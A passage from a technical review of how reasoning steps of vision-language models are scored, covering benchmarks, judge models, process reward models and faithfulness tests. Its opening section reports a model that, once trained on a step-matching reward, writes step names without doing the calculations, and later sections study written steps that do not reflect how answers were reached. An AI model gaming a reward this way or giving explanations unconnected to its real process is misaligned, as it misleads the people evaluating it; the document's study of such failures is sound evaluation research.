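The most successful version first trained the model on answers alone, then added the step reward, starting with questions that have short references. This raised Qwen2.5-VL-3B's accuracy from 39.85% to 47.52% and its Match F1 from 0.480 to 0.633. Rewarding only correct answers gave an accuracy of 44.30%. Without the staged schedule, the step reward gave the same Match F1 of 0.633 but an accuracy of only 41.40%, so the step score can rise a lot without much improvement in the answers.

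A second small model, InternVL3.5-4B, went from 3.75 to 9.49 steps per question, and its Match F1 rose from 0.432 to 0.833. The new score is higher than that of any of the 20 models in the main test, although nine of them answer more questions correctly.

One example shows how a model can write matching steps without doing the calculations. The question asks for the area of a rectangle around a circle of radius 5, with sides in the ratio 2:1. Before training, Qwen worked out a width of 10 and a length of 20 and answered 200. After training, it wrote steps such as "Identify the radius of the circle" and "Calculate the length of the rectangle", gave no values, and answered 100. All six of its steps matched the reference solution. Barrios and Jin acknowledge that the reward can't check whether the calculations are right.

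A score is a weaker test once it has been used as a reward, because training reinforces anything that raises the score, and naming a step can raise it as much as carrying the step out. A high Match F1 after training may therefore mean better reasoning or just closer imitation of the references' style. To tell which, a team needs a measure that wasn't used in training, such as hand-labelled steps from a sample of responses produced before and after training.

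### Questions with more than one valid solution

Even a perfect matching rule would score a model too low if it solved the problem in a way the reference doesn't include, such as counting gridline spaces in the bar chart. CRYSTAL's merging may make this worse. If one reference writer subtracts two readings and another counts spaces, the merged list can contain steps from both methods, and a model that uses only one of them can't reach full recall.

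Reference-based scoring of visual reasoning goes back at least to VRC-Bench, which *LlamaV-o1* introduced in January 2025. The benchmark scores both the reasoning steps and the final answer, using a language model to compare them with a single reference. A month later, *MME-CoT* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) accounted for questions that can be solved in more than one way. Its annotators had to write down every possible method for a question, and recall is calculated using only the method that the response matches best.

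MME-CoT's references are also much shorter than CRYSTAL's. The annotators kept only the steps that a solution needs, which left 3,865 for 837 reasoning questions, or about 4.6 each. GPT-4o identifies which of these steps appear in a response. To measure precision, it splits the response into steps and accepts any step that is in the reference or is correct according to the annotations. A valid step that is missing from the reference therefore doesn't lower precision, provided that GPT-4o labels it as valid. Perception and inference steps also get separate scores.

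*Unveiling Fine-Grained Visual Traces* (2026) introduced StepSTEM, a set of 283 graduate-level problems, mostly in engineering and physics. Eight experts prepared the problems. 72 of the problems have a second reference solution, and 14 of those also have a third. The experts accepted an alternative only if it used a substantially different method. In one problem about two rotating masses, the first solution calculates the angular momentum of each mass directly, while the second uses the inertia tensor, which describes how the mass is distributed. GPT-5.4's solution was closest to the first and Gemini 3.1 Pro's to the second, and both got the right answer.

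The program scores a response against each reference and keeps the best score. This is fairer than using a single reference, but three-quarters of the problems have only one. Taking the best of several scores also gives a response more chances to match by luck, so scores on problems with different numbers of references aren't strictly comparable.

### Aligning steps in order

StepSTEM compares text steps in sequence. A language model, Qwen3.5-9B, scores the similarity of each pair of reference and response steps, and dynamic programming finds the best alignment. The alignment can skip steps, but the matches must stay in order. If a response's second step matches the reference's third, its later steps can't match the reference's first or second.

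Dynamic programming solves this by building up from shorter sequences. Let s(i, j) be the similarity between reference step i and response step j. In the usual form of the method, the best total for the first i reference steps and the first j response steps is

T(i, j) = max( T(i−1, j), T(i, j−1), T(i−1, j−1) + s(i, j) ).

The first two options skip a step and the third matches the pair. Here are some invented similarities for the model that reads bar B first:

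| | "Bar B reaches 25" | "Bar A reaches 40" | "40 − 25 = 15" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference: bar A reaches 40 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Reference: bar B reaches 25 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Reference: 40 − 25 = 15 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

The two correct matches for the bars would cross, so the alignment can keep only one, for a total of 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8. Matching each bar with the wrong one gives a higher total, 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.9 = 2.1, so the method uses those matches. The average similarity is then 0.7 instead of 0.9. As with Ordered Match F1, the model loses points for a harmless choice of order, but here the alignment also links each reading to the wrong bar.

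The text score averages only the matched pairs, so skipping a reference step doesn't directly lower it. To catch omissions, StepSTEM adds a coverage score, which uses Qwen3.5-9B to identify which points of the reference appear anywhere in the response.

### Zeros for models that don't draw

Almost half of StepSTEM's reference steps are visual (3.3 of 7.2 on average). These steps are images, such as diagrams, in which experts have boxed the relevant parts. A model gets no credit for these steps unless it generates images of its own. A program then checks whether any patch of a generated image resembles the boxed area, rather than measuring box overlap.

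Scoring visual steps as well as text steps puts text-only models at a large disadvantage. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 66.13 out of 100 for matching text steps and 0 for visual steps, for a combined score of 36.65. It tied with Claude Opus 4.6 for the highest accuracy on problems with a written answer (38.29%). GPT-5.4 with an image generator answered only 33.21% correctly but had an overall process score of 71.52, compared with 38.13 for Gemini. Gemini got the zero because it didn't draw anything, so the score doesn't show whether it read the original figure correctly.

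The visual score also seems lenient towards models that do draw. Janus-Pro, an open model, answered 0.37% of the problems correctly but scored 53.20 for visual steps, not far below the 61.83 that GPT-5.4 scored with its image generator.

StepSTEM's scores are higher for responses with right answers, which the paper takes as evidence that the scores measure the quality of reasoning. The difference is small for matched text steps, where Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 71.26 when its answer was right and 63.54 when it was wrong. With the zeros for visual steps included, the averages are closer, at 38.42 and 35.71. These averages fit two explanations. Most of the steps leading to a wrong answer may be correct, with the model slipping only once, which is plausible in a seven-step problem. Or the similarity measure may not distinguish a correct step from a false one on the same topic.

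The gap in coverage is much larger, at 87.27 against 61.74 for Gemini's text. But the judge is instructed to treat a clearly correct final derivation as evidence that the response covers intermediate steps it omits. A right answer can therefore raise the coverage score directly, which probably accounts for some of the gap.

For 20 problems and four models, the paper also compares the automatic scores with those of three experts, who counted how many reference steps each response completed in order before it went wrong. The two sets of scores tend to rise and fall together, but the paper describes the agreement only qualitatively.

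### Asking fixed questions along the way

Fan, Liang and colleagues (2025) consider language-model judges too unreliable for scoring steps in a benchmark, so in *V-REX* they turn each step into a multiple-choice question, which avoids matching free text. V-REX has 702 problems, with an average of 3.57 questions each, including the final one. Five PhD-level annotators wrote the chains of questions, and other annotators checked each chain in two rounds.

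The benchmark measures two abilities separately. In the "following" task, the model answers the prepared questions in order and can see its own earlier answers. In the "planning" task, it chooses the most helpful next question from a list and then receives the correct answer to that question. Each score is the share of intermediate choices the model gets right, so a program can do all the marking. GPT-5 scored 84.6% for following and 84.4% for planning.

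For the bar chart, the questions would ask for the height of A, the height of B and the difference. The model that misreads both bars would answer 45, 30 and 15, so its following score would be zero although its final answer is right. In V-REX, when GPT-5 got at least one intermediate answer wrong, it still reached the right final answer 53.6% of the time. For the other large models, the figure was between 45.6% and 63.2%. Some of these successes will be lucky guesses, since the final question is also multiple-choice.

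The answer options have to include the misreadings that a team wants to detect. If bar A is at 40 and the choices are 20, 40 and 60, a model that reads it as 45 will pick 40 and get full credit.

Most models answered the final question more accurately after going through V-REX's chain of questions than when asked directly. V-REX, like the extra questions in MMEvalPro, therefore doesn't show what a model would write when working through the problem by itself.

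## Checking steps against the image with a model

People have to prepare reference solutions and questions for every item, and they can't anticipate every false statement a model might make. A judge model needs only the image, the question and the response. In December 2025, Uppaal and colleagues used judges to measure how often models' perception steps are false.

### The unfaithful perception rate

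The judge first describes the image, then goes through the response sentence by sentence. It labels each sentence as perception or reasoning. It then labels each perception sentence faithful if it matches the image, or unfaithful if it misrepresents or contradicts it. Reasoning sentences get no second label, and the prompt tells the judge not to evaluate the final answer. Over a whole dataset,

unfaithful perception rate = unfaithful perception steps / all perception steps.

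The bar-chart model that reads 45 and 30 has a rate of 2/2 = 100%, although its answer is right. However, a model can lower its rate by stating obvious facts. If the same response also included "The chart has two bars" and "The bars are labelled A and B", the rate would drop to 50% with the same two misreadings. It therefore makes sense to also report the number of false perception steps per response.

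### How closely judges match people

Uppaal and colleagues tested the judges on 300 responses that ThinkLite-VL, a small model trained to reason, gave to questions from MMEvalPro. Two of the researchers counted the perception steps and the unfaithful steps in each response, and four judges did the same. The table shows the intraclass correlation between the judges' counts and the researchers' counts, which is 1 for perfect agreement and around 0 for none.

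| Judge | Perception steps | Unfaithful steps |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.94 | 0.66 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.87 | 0.66 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 0.54 | 0.45 |

The best judge models are good at distinguishing perception steps from reasoning steps, but noticeably worse at telling whether a perception step matches the image. Claude 4 Sonnet's score for unfaithful steps also varied by source, from 0.56 on ScienceQA to 0.73 on MathVista. Having the model describe the image first made little difference, since it scored 0.66 overall without doing so.

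These figures compare how many steps the judge and the annotator marked as unfaithful, not which ones. In a published example, the model counts 5 particles in one solution and 4 in another, and the annotator recorded two perception steps, one of them unfaithful. A judge that marked the wrong step as unfaithful would still match the annotator's total. This form of the correlation, as usually defined, also ignores constant differences, so a judge that found exactly one extra false step in every response would still score 1. Comparing the labels sentence by sentence would reveal both problems.

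Human annotators found an average of 0.6 unfaithful steps among about 3.3 perception steps per response, or about 18%. Claude 4 Sonnet, acting as the judge, found a rate of 13.4% for the same model on MMEvalPro's perception questions. The different questions could explain the gap, but it is a reason to check whether the judge misses errors.

### Unfaithful steps and right answers

Uppaal and colleagues measured the rate for four small reasoning models from 2025, all trained from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with Claude 4 Sonnet as the judge. To try to lower it, they used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to look for the first unfaithful step in a response. The reasoning model then rewrote that sentence, with up to three attempts, and continued from there. The table shows the results before and after this procedure. MMVP has 300 questions about visual details, and HallusionBench tests for hallucinations and susceptibility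 to visual illusions.

| Model and dataset | Unfaithful perception rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ThinkLite-VL, MMEvalPro | 13.4% → 4.8% | 78.7% → 82.8% |
| ThinkLite-VL, HallusionBench | 22.0% → 7.9% | 55.3% → 64.3% |
| ThinkLite-VL, MMVP | 8.4% → 1.7% | 35.0% → 39.7% |
| OpenVLThinker, MMVP | 11.8% → 2.3% | 50.7% → 47.7% |
| Ocean-R1, MMVP | 8.2% → 1.4% | 41.3% → 41.7% |
| MM-Eureka, MMVP | 6.9% → 3.1% | 30.7% → 37.3% |

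Before any rewriting, OpenVLThinker had both the highest unfaithful perception rate on MMVP and the highest accuracy, while MM-Eureka had the lowest of both. Four models are too few to establish that more accurate models describe images less faithfully, but a team that chose the most accurate of these models would not have chosen the one that described the images most faithfully.

Rewriting lowered the rate in every case. Of 5,532 flagged steps, the model fixed 38% on the first attempt and another 22% on the second or third. The other 40% still failed, and Uppaal and colleagues suggest that the model probably lacked the visual knowledge to describe those parts of the image correctly.

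The gains in accuracy are harder to interpret, because the detector, Claude, is a much stronger model than the one it corrects. Suppose the weaker model writes that a door is open and Claude rejects the sentence. The weaker model can then write that the door is closed without interpreting the image any more accurately. Some of the improvement may therefore come from information that Claude's rejections give the weaker model.

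The choice of detector also mattered more for accuracy than for the rate. With Qwen2.5-VL-72B as the detector, ThinkLite-VL's rate on MMVP fell to 2.1%, almost as low as with Claude, but its accuracy fell from 35.0% to 32.0%. The accuracy drop is only nine questions and could be chance, but the result shows that a large drop in the rate can come with no gain in accuracy.

### Checking claims against facts extracted separately

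A confident misreading of the image may sway a judge that sees the image and the response together. *Grounding the Score* (Wang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) proposes Explicit Visual Premise Verification (EVPV), which separates the two. The model being scored must state the visual fact that each step relies on, or "null" if there is none, and these statements form a checklist. A second model, the extractor, receives the image and the question but not the response, and lists the relevant facts, each with a confidence between 0 and 1. The extractor runs once per question, and its list can be reused for any number of responses.

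A program then gives each claim j on the checklist a support score pⱼ. For a number, the claim counts as supported if

|claimed value − extracted value| / max(|claimed value|, 1) < 0.15,

and pⱼ is then the extractor's confidence in that fact. If the values are too far apart, or the extractor listed no such fact, pⱼ is 0. A claim that the program can't parse gets 0.5. The reliability of a response with M claims is the geometric mean of its support scores, with a tiny constant added to avoid multiplying by zero:

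r = [(p₁ + 0.000001) × … × (p_M + 0.000001)]^(1/M).

A separate step verifier gives every step a base reward between −1 (wrong) and 1 (correct). The reliability determines how much of this reward the visual steps keep:

α = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(r − 0.5))), and final reward = α × base reward.

Steps marked "null" keep their full base reward.

Suppose the extractor correctly finds 40 and 25 in the bar chart, with a confidence of 0.9 in each. The table shows three possible responses.

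| Model's readings | Support for A | Support for B | Reliability r | Share of reward kept, α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 and 25 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.98 |
| 45 and 30 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.007 |
| 45 and 25 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.98 |

Reading 40 as 45 is within the tolerance, since 5/45 = 0.11, but reading 25 as 30 isn't, since 5/30 = 0.17. The method therefore catches the model that misreads both bars, but only because of its error on bar B. The model that misreads only bar A gets the same reliability as one that reads the chart perfectly, although its answer is wrong. A tolerance based on the spacing of the gridlines would suit charts better than a percentage of the value.

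Even when the method works, it doesn't record misreadings as errors. If the verifier wrongly gave each misreading a base reward of 0.8, gating lowers it to about 0.005, which removes the credit but leaves the reward neutral. If the verifier correctly gave it −0.8, gating raises it to about −0.005, which erases a correct detection. A team that wants to count misreadings should use the support scores directly and treat a contradicted claim as a possible error to check.

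Gating is better suited to its main purpose, choosing among several responses to the same question. Wang and colleagues rescale each reward R to (R + 1)/2 and take the geometric mean over all steps. If every base reward is 0.8, the response with two misreadings scores 0.61 and the correct one scores 0.90, so the program picks the correct one.

The benefit varied. When InternVL2.5-8B generated eight responses to each MathVista question, the EVPV verifier chose a correct one 76.3% of the time, compared with 68.5% for VisualPRM and 64.5% for a single response. On the MathVerse questions that put all the information in the image, VisualPRM did better, at 35.8% against 29.5% for EVPV.

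### Errors in the checklist and the extracted facts

The checklist relies on the model to report which of its steps use the image. People checked 1,780 steps and found that models had written "null" for 5.9% of those that needed the image, so these steps are not gated. The rate was 10.6% for the smallest model and 1.2% for the largest.

People also checked the extracted facts for 534 questions. They found that 82% were true, and that the extractor had found 92% of the facts a solution needed. The results for numbers were close to the average (83% and 90%), but relations such as "parallel" or "equal" were true less often (74%).

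Those figures are good for a small model, but with a geometric mean, a single missing fact can greatly reduce the reward for every correct reading. Suppose a response contains five correct readings and the extractor misses each fact with a probability of 10%, independently of the others. The chance that at least one fact is missing is then 41%. If one is missing and the other four claims each have a support score of 0.9, the reliability is 0.06, and all five correct readings lose about 99% of their reward. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a single reliability score can spread a local problem to the whole response, and they propose scoring each step separately as future work.

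### How well judges find wrong steps

The steps in VisualProcessBench are labelled by hand, so it can be used to test judges directly. The usual measure is macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for correct and incorrect steps. Wang and colleagues tested general models as judges, with and without EVPV, and compared them with models trained for the task. EVPV-PRM is their own step verifier.

| Judge | Alone | With EVPV |
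|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.13 | 68.64 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6-Vision | 62.77 | 64.91 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 58.51 | 65.45 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 57.19 | 59.99 |
| GPT-4o mini | 53.57 | 54.29 |
| EVPV-PRM (7B) | – | 67.46 |
| VisualPRM-8B | 62.00 | – |
| TIM-PRM-8B | 61.70 | – |

These scores are weaker than they may look. About 68% of the non-neutral steps in the benchmark are correct, so labelling steps by tossing a coin would give a macro-F1 of about 48. A judge that was right about 70% of the correct steps and 70% of the incorrect ones would get about 68, close to the best scores in the table, yet nearly half of the steps it flagged as incorrect would be correct. However, Gemini 2.5 Pro dates from 2025, and newer models may well do better.

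The gains from EVPV probably don't come from gating. Gating multiplies a step's reward by a positive number, which never changes the reward's sign, and under the published formulas the sign determines whether the step counts as correct. With EVPV, the general models also received the extracted facts in their prompts, which could easily explain the improvement. However, changing the threshold in the gating formula shifted EVPV-PRM's score by up to 0.7 points, which should be impossible if only the sign counts.

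EVPV-PRM's score fell from 67.46 to 62.11 without the facts and to 59.82 when Wang and colleagues shuffled them, so wrong facts were worse than none. It scored 54.93 with the facts but no image, and 48.23 with neither, which is no better than random guessing.

A more recent model, BayesianPRM from October 2026, is designed to make step scores less overconfident. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (Qiao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why a process reward model may be wrong. Its training may not cover the new problem, or its labels may come from a stronger model than the one now solving the problem, which makes success look too likely. BayesianPRM makes 20 predictions for each step and averages them, using a small network to give more weight to those it estimates to be reliable. A further adjustment favours the lower predictions.

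On VisualProcessBench, BayesianPRM scored 62.23 overall, compared with 59.79 for a standard process reward model trained on the same dataset. These are micro-F1 scores, calculated over all steps together, so they aren't comparable with the overall scores in the table. If micro-F1 has its usual meaning here, it equals the percentage of steps labelled correctly, and calling every step correct would score 68, higher than either model.

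BayesianPRM's macro-F1 scores on the benchmark's five sources ranged from 61.1 to 64.1. EVPV-PRM scored higher on every source, from 65.3 to 69.6. The two papers used different cut-offs for calling a step correct, which may account for part of the gap.

BayesianPRM also estimates the chance that the solution will reach the right answer, not whether the image supports a step. Like continuation sampling, it can therefore give a high score to misreadings that cancel out.

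### Tests with inserted errors

Labelling natural errors by hand is slow, so some benchmarks start with a correct solution and insert a known error. Chan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built PRMBench-V this way in *Benchmarking Fine-Grained Error Detection in Multimodal Reasoning*. It has 907 questions, mostly in mathematics and science, and nine versions of each solution with different kinds of error, making 8,163 cases in total. The errors include redundant steps, circular reasoning, overconfident claims and misperceptions of the image.

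GPT-4o wrote the original solutions. Chan and colleagues checked each solution by removing its last step and asking three models to finish it, and kept it only if all three reached the right answer. GPT-4o then inserted the errors and adjusted the later steps to fit, and people reviewed the results.

Like continuation sampling, the check with three models would have accepted the bar-chart example. The human reviewers may have caught such cases, because they had to confirm that the original solution was sound. If they missed one, a judge that correctly flagged the misreading in the original solution would not get credit.

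Even the best models, which were general models prompted to act as judges, identified the errors in only about 30% of cases. Gemini 1.5 Pro did best, with 34% overall and 30% for misperceptions, while GPT-4o got 27% and 20%. The two models trained as process reward models did worse, with 16% for URSA-RM-8B and 14% for MM-PRM, even though they were given the number of steps to flag.

The scoring is strict because a judge must flag every wrong step and no others. If a judge labels 86% of steps correctly and its mistakes are independent, it would get every label right in only about 35% of seven-step solutions. So judges with these low scores may still label single steps fairly well. The scores are also for models from 2024 and 2025.

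Chan and colleagues report that judges with higher benchmark scores were also better at choosing among 16 responses to questions from a science dataset, with a correlation of 0.86. This is encouraging, but they tested only seven judges, so the 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.3 to 0.98. Some of the benchmark's questions also come from that dataset.

In *PRISM-Bench* (Qian, Wan and colleagues, 2025), a judge only has to name the first wrong step in a solution. The benchmark uses 1,044 visual puzzles and their solutions from an exercise book. OpenAI's o3 divided each solution into steps, inserted an error at a random step and rewrote everything after it to match. Skywork-R1V3-38B named the first wrong step for 62.3% of the puzzles and GPT-5 for 52.6%. Qian and colleagues describe scores of around 20% as near chance.

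GPT-5 solved the most puzzles (39.6%) but ranked sixth at finding errors. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a much smaller model, was better than GPT-5 at finding errors overall (57.0%) but worse when the error was a visual or spatial misperception (42.4%, against 54.2% for GPT-5). The misperception results are more relevant than the overall ranking for labeling steps against the image.

VLRMBench, another benchmark from 2025, tests vision-language reward models on tasks beyond checking steps. Wang and colleagues leave such broader tests of EVPV to future work.

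### Do inserted errors resemble natural ones?

Some inserted errors are suspicious from their wording alone. In one PRISM-Bench puzzle, the original step says that two creases in a sheet of paper aren't parallel. The altered step argues that because they cross the same general area, "effectively, they are parallel for our purposes". A careful reader would doubt this without seeing the image. A real misreading, such as "bar A reaches 45", is usually worded just like a correct reading. Other insertions are more realistic, such as one that changes "parallel" to "perpendicular" in an otherwise normal sentence.

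The mixture of errors is also artificial. PRMBench-V gives its nine kinds of error equal weight, so misperceptions make up a ninth of the cases. Wang and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro, with some human review, to classify the incorrect steps in VisualProcessBench and found that misinterpreting the image was the most common cause.

Natural misreadings tend to occur where the image is hard to read, and a judge is likely to make mistakes there too. A program that inserts an error at a random step may well put it where the image is easy to read. High scores on inserted errors would therefore be weak evidence that a judge can find natural ones. Low scores are more informative, since a judge that misses obvious contradictions is unlikely to find subtle ones.

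Inserted errors still have the advantage of known positions, whereas people sometimes mislabel natural errors. A team can make inserted errors more realistic by collecting real misreadings from one model's responses and inserting them into correct solutions to the same questions. It should also run the judge without the image. If the judge finds nearly as many errors that way, the test mostly measures the judge's ability to spot odd wording.

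### When the judge misreads the image too

The main objection to using a judge is that it is also a vision-language model, so it may misread the image in the same way as the model it scores. If it also reads bar A as 45, it will accept the false step. It will also reject the step "bar A reaches 40" from a model that read the chart correctly, and that model would then get a higher unfaithful perception rate than the one that misread it.

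Even models from different developers may misread an image in the same way. On VLMs-are-Biased, the set of altered pictures such as animals with an extra leg, Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B each answered fewer than one question in twelve correctly. If asked to check the other's claim that an altered animal has the usual number of legs, either model would probably have agreed.

The experiment with rewritten steps has a version of this problem. Claude 3.7 Sonnet decided which steps the model had to rewrite, and Claude 4 Sonnet then scored the result. On a separate set of steps, the two judges' labels matched almost perfectly, with an F1 of 97.8 for unfaithful steps. Both agreed much less closely with people, though that comparison used a different measure. A step rewritten until it passes one Claude model's check should also pass the other's, whether or not it is true.

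EVPV extracts the facts separately, which removes one source of bias because the extractor isn't given the claim that bar A reaches 45. The judge in Uppaal and colleagues' method also describes the image first, but its prompt already contains the response, which may influence the description.

Extracting facts separately seems to help even when it adds little new information. EVPV's extractor was trained on facts written by Qwen3-VL-235B, yet that model gained the most as a judge (6.9 points) when it received the extractor's facts. But an extractor can misread the chart, and EVPV's extractor and step verifier are both trained from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, so they may share its weaknesses.

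Tools offer a check that depends less on a model's perception. TIM-PRM, one of the trained judges in the VisualProcessBench table, uses tools to query the image for more evidence on about 21% of steps. For a bar chart, a program could measure the bar's height in pixels and convert it using the axis scale. But the judge must still choose what to measure. In the protein-gel example, an accurate measurement of the arrow tip would have confirmed the wrong reading.

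Using a judge from a different family than the model it scores is an easy precaution, but there is little evidence that it helps. Uppaal and colleagues scored models trained from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B agreed with people almost as well as Claude 4 Sonnet did (0.66 against 0.69). The gap would probably be larger if being in the same family had made the judge and the scored models share many misreadings. But these are only comparisons of counts, and the altered pictures show that models from different families can make the same mistake.

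Only people can measure how often a judge shares a model's misreadings. Suppose a judge labels 1,000 perception steps and flags 100. Checking those 100 shows how many flags are justified, but any shared misreadings are among the 900 steps that the judge accepted, so an audit also needs a random sample of those.

If people have already recorded the true values for a question, the judge can use them instead of reading the image itself. It then only has to compare two numbers, such as 45 and 40. This works only for facts that someone recorded, so if a model describes a third bar that doesn't exist, the judge may still have to check the chart.

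## Whether the written steps led to the answer

Judges and annotators grade the steps a model writes, but the model may have reached its answer another way and written steps to go with it. Even perfect step labels would then describe the explanation rather than the process that produced the answer.

Factors other than the written steps can have a large effect on a model's answers. In *SPD-Faith Bench*, Lv, Feng and colleagues (2026) added a textual hint to the prompts for MathVision, a set of mathematics problems with figures, and GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 33.5% to 69.9%. The figures were unchanged, so the additional correct answers depended on the hint, regardless of the geometry in the model's written steps.

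### True steps and influential steps

In *Faithful-First Reasoning, Planning, and Acting for Multimodal LLMs*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) distinguish two properties that people often call "faithfulness". Perceptual faithfulness means that a step matches the image, and behavioral faithfulness means that the steps reflect how the model reached its answer. The unfaithful perception rate, which judges estimate by comparing steps with the image, measures only perceptual faithfulness.

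Whether a step is true and whether it influenced the answer are separate questions. Suppose the bar chart has the title "A leads B by 15". One model copies 15 from the title, then writes that A reaches 40, B reaches 25 and the difference is 15. All three steps are true, but none of them influenced the answer. Another model reads A as 45 and B as 25, subtracts and answers 20. Its reading of A is wrong, but its answer depends on that reading. Li and colleagues give a similar example in which a model described a bicycle as yellow, apparently because of a yellow bus nearby, and answered yellow.

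Step labels would catch the second model's error, but they can't distinguish the first model from one that measured the bars. Li and colleagues chose to measure only whether the steps are true, because whether they influenced the answer depends on internal processes that an evaluator can't inspect. They hypothesize that a model whose steps match the image will also tend to base its answer on them, but the model that copied the title shows how this could fail.

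### Changing a step to see whether the answer follows

An evaluator can test whether a written step influenced the answer by changing the step and letting the model continue. The model that reads the bars as 45 and 30 gets the right answer, 15, because its two errors cancel. The evaluator stops it after the second reading, replaces 45 with the true value of 40, and lets it finish. If the model now answers 10, which is wrong, the written readings determined its answer. If it had taken the 15 from the chart's title, the change would not have affected its answer.

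Models often answer differently from run to run, so the test needs a control in which the model continues from the unedited text. If the model answers 10 in 60 of 100 runs with the edit and in 2 of 100 without it, the edit raises the rate of that answer by about 58 percentage points. Counting every changed answer, instead of only changes to 10, would mix the edit's effect with random variation.

If the answer stays at 15, the result is harder to interpret. The model may never have relied on the written readings. Or it may have looked at the chart again and gone back to its own reading of 45, in which case the original step could still have mattered.

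Changing the image doesn't show whether the written steps led to the answer. If someone redraws bar A at 50, the written reading and the answer may both change because both depend on the chart, even if the answer doesn't depend on the written reading. The USE rate, which compares the answers given for pairs of images, has the same limit. To isolate the influence of the text, the evaluator has to change the text and keep the image the same.

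### Corrupting the pictures a model works with

Some models highlight objects or draw lines on the image as they reason, then continue from the edited picture. In *See2Think*, Yan, Yan and colleagues (2026) secretly corrupted these pictures to test whether models rely on them.

Their benchmark has 1,200 problems in 12 categories of 100. To exclude problems that a model could solve from a description, they had one model write a detailed caption and another try to answer from the caption five times. They dropped the problem if at least three tries succeeded. They then ran four models, GPT-5.5, o3, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Qwen3-VL-32B, in four settings:

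- The model reasons in text about the original image.
- The model proposes edits to the image, but nobody carries them out.
- A separate image editor carries out the edits and returns the new picture.
- The editor returns a natural-looking picture with a misleading change to something that matters for the problem. The model isn't told.

The table shows accuracy in three of these settings, averaged over the four models.

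| Problems | Text only | Requested edits | Corrupted edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2D diagrams and puzzles (600) | 47.5% | 43.0% | 42.9% |
| 3D scenes (200) | 63.4% | 63.6% | 50.0% |
| Real-world images (400) | 39.1% | 38.8% | 38.4% |
| All (1,200) | 47.3% | 45.0% | 42.6% |

In 3D scenes, corruption lowered accuracy by almost 14 percentage points, ranging from 5 points for GPT-5.5 to 19.5 for o3. The requested edits had barely helped compared with text alone. A model can therefore depend on a picture without benefiting from it, so it makes sense to test influence separately from usefulness.

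Over all the problems, corrupting the edits lowered each model's accuracy by only 0.9 to 4.4 points. This doesn't show that the pictures had little influence elsewhere, because the models still had the original image and could recover. In some categories, accuracy was also too low to fall much. No model got more than 4% of the robot manipulation problems right in any setting. Accuracy also misses changes from one wrong answer to another. GPT-5.5 changed its answer on 52% of the problems when the edits were corrupted, although its accuracy fell by just 2.3 points. But some of those answers would probably have changed in a second run with the requested edits too, so the 52% needs to be compared with how often answers change between two such runs.

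The corruptions also didn't always work. People checked 120 of them against five criteria, such as whether the change was relevant to the question and left the rest of the image alone, and only 68 (56.7%) had no failures. In those 68 cases, corruption lowered accuracy by 8.8 points, from 29 correct answers to 23. That is a larger drop than the overall average, but a difference of only six answers. The requested edits were often faulty too, so the experiment partly compared flawed images with more flawed ones. Cleaner edits in both settings might well have produced a larger drop.

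### Can a judge tell from the text whether a picture was used?

GPT-5.4 chose the most important visual step in each of the 4,800 trajectories with requested edits and rated it 0, 0.5 or 1 on three measures. Action relevance is whether the edit targets something useful for the problem. Render faithfulness is whether the returned picture shows the requested edit. Feedback uptake is whether the later reasoning uses that picture.

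The four models averaged 0.96 to 0.99 for action relevance but only 0.59 to 0.63 for render faithfulness. The edits they specified were usually sensible, but the results were often poor. A separate program makes the edits, so many of these failures may not come from the model under test.

Feedback uptake is meant to measure the pictures' influence from the text of the response, and the corrupted pictures can be used to check it. If the rating is valid, corruption should lower accuracy more where uptake is high. It did in 3D scenes, where accuracy fell by 3.5 points at an uptake of 0, 10.3 at 0.5 and 15.5 at 1, though the first two figures are rough because each group has fewer than 90 trajectories. At an uptake of 1, however, accuracy fell by only 1.1 points on 2D problems and rose by 0.7 on real-world images. A response that clearly refers to a picture is therefore some evidence of influence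 in 3D scenes, but See2Think doesn't establish the same for other images.

Two people reviewed GPT-5.4's ratings for 240 trajectories, which Yan and colleagues chose to include many failures.

| GPT-5.4's judgement | Fully reasonable, first reviewer | Fully reasonable, second reviewer | At least partly reasonable, both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of key step | 88.8% | 87.9% | 94.4% |
| Action relevance | 87.1% | 62.5% | 96.9% |
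| Render faithfulness | 83.8% | 56.7% | 92.9% |
| Feedback uptake | 87.5% | 71.7% | 95.0% |

The right-hand column is reassuring, but the reviewers disagreed about what counts as fully reasonable, especially for action relevance and render faithfulness. They also saw GPT-5.4's scores and explanations before judging them, which may have influenced their judgments. Having people rate the same trajectories without seeing GPT-5.4's scores or explanations would be a stronger test.

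### A faithfulness score that measures truth

SPD-Faith Bench has 3,000 pairs of photographs that differ in one to five places, where an object has changed colour, moved or disappeared. A model has to find the differences, which it can't do from general knowledge. On the 1,000 pairs with several differences, GLM-4.5V, an open model from 2025, scored 92.5% for "difference sensitivity" but 58.3% for "difference reasoning faithfulness", the kind of gap that Lv and colleagues describe as "seeing but lying".

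They define the first measure in two ways. The main text describes it as the rate at which a model detects that there is any difference. The appendix gives a formula for how close the model's count n is to the true count m:

difference sensitivity = max(0, 1 − |n − m|/m).

The formula doesn't fit the published results. An exact count earns full marks, so a model's average score can't be lower than its share of exact counts, but it is lower for five of the twelve models. The 92.5% is therefore probably the rate of detecting any difference at all. If it did follow the formula, it would be less impressive, because a model that always answered "three" would score at least 69%.

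Reasoning faithfulness is the percentage of the differences a model describes in a pair that are real, as judged by GPT-4o. A model that describes two real differences and two invented ones scores 50%. Nobody changed a description to see whether the model's answer changed too, so GLM-4.5V's score of 58.3% doesn't show whether its steps influenced its answers.

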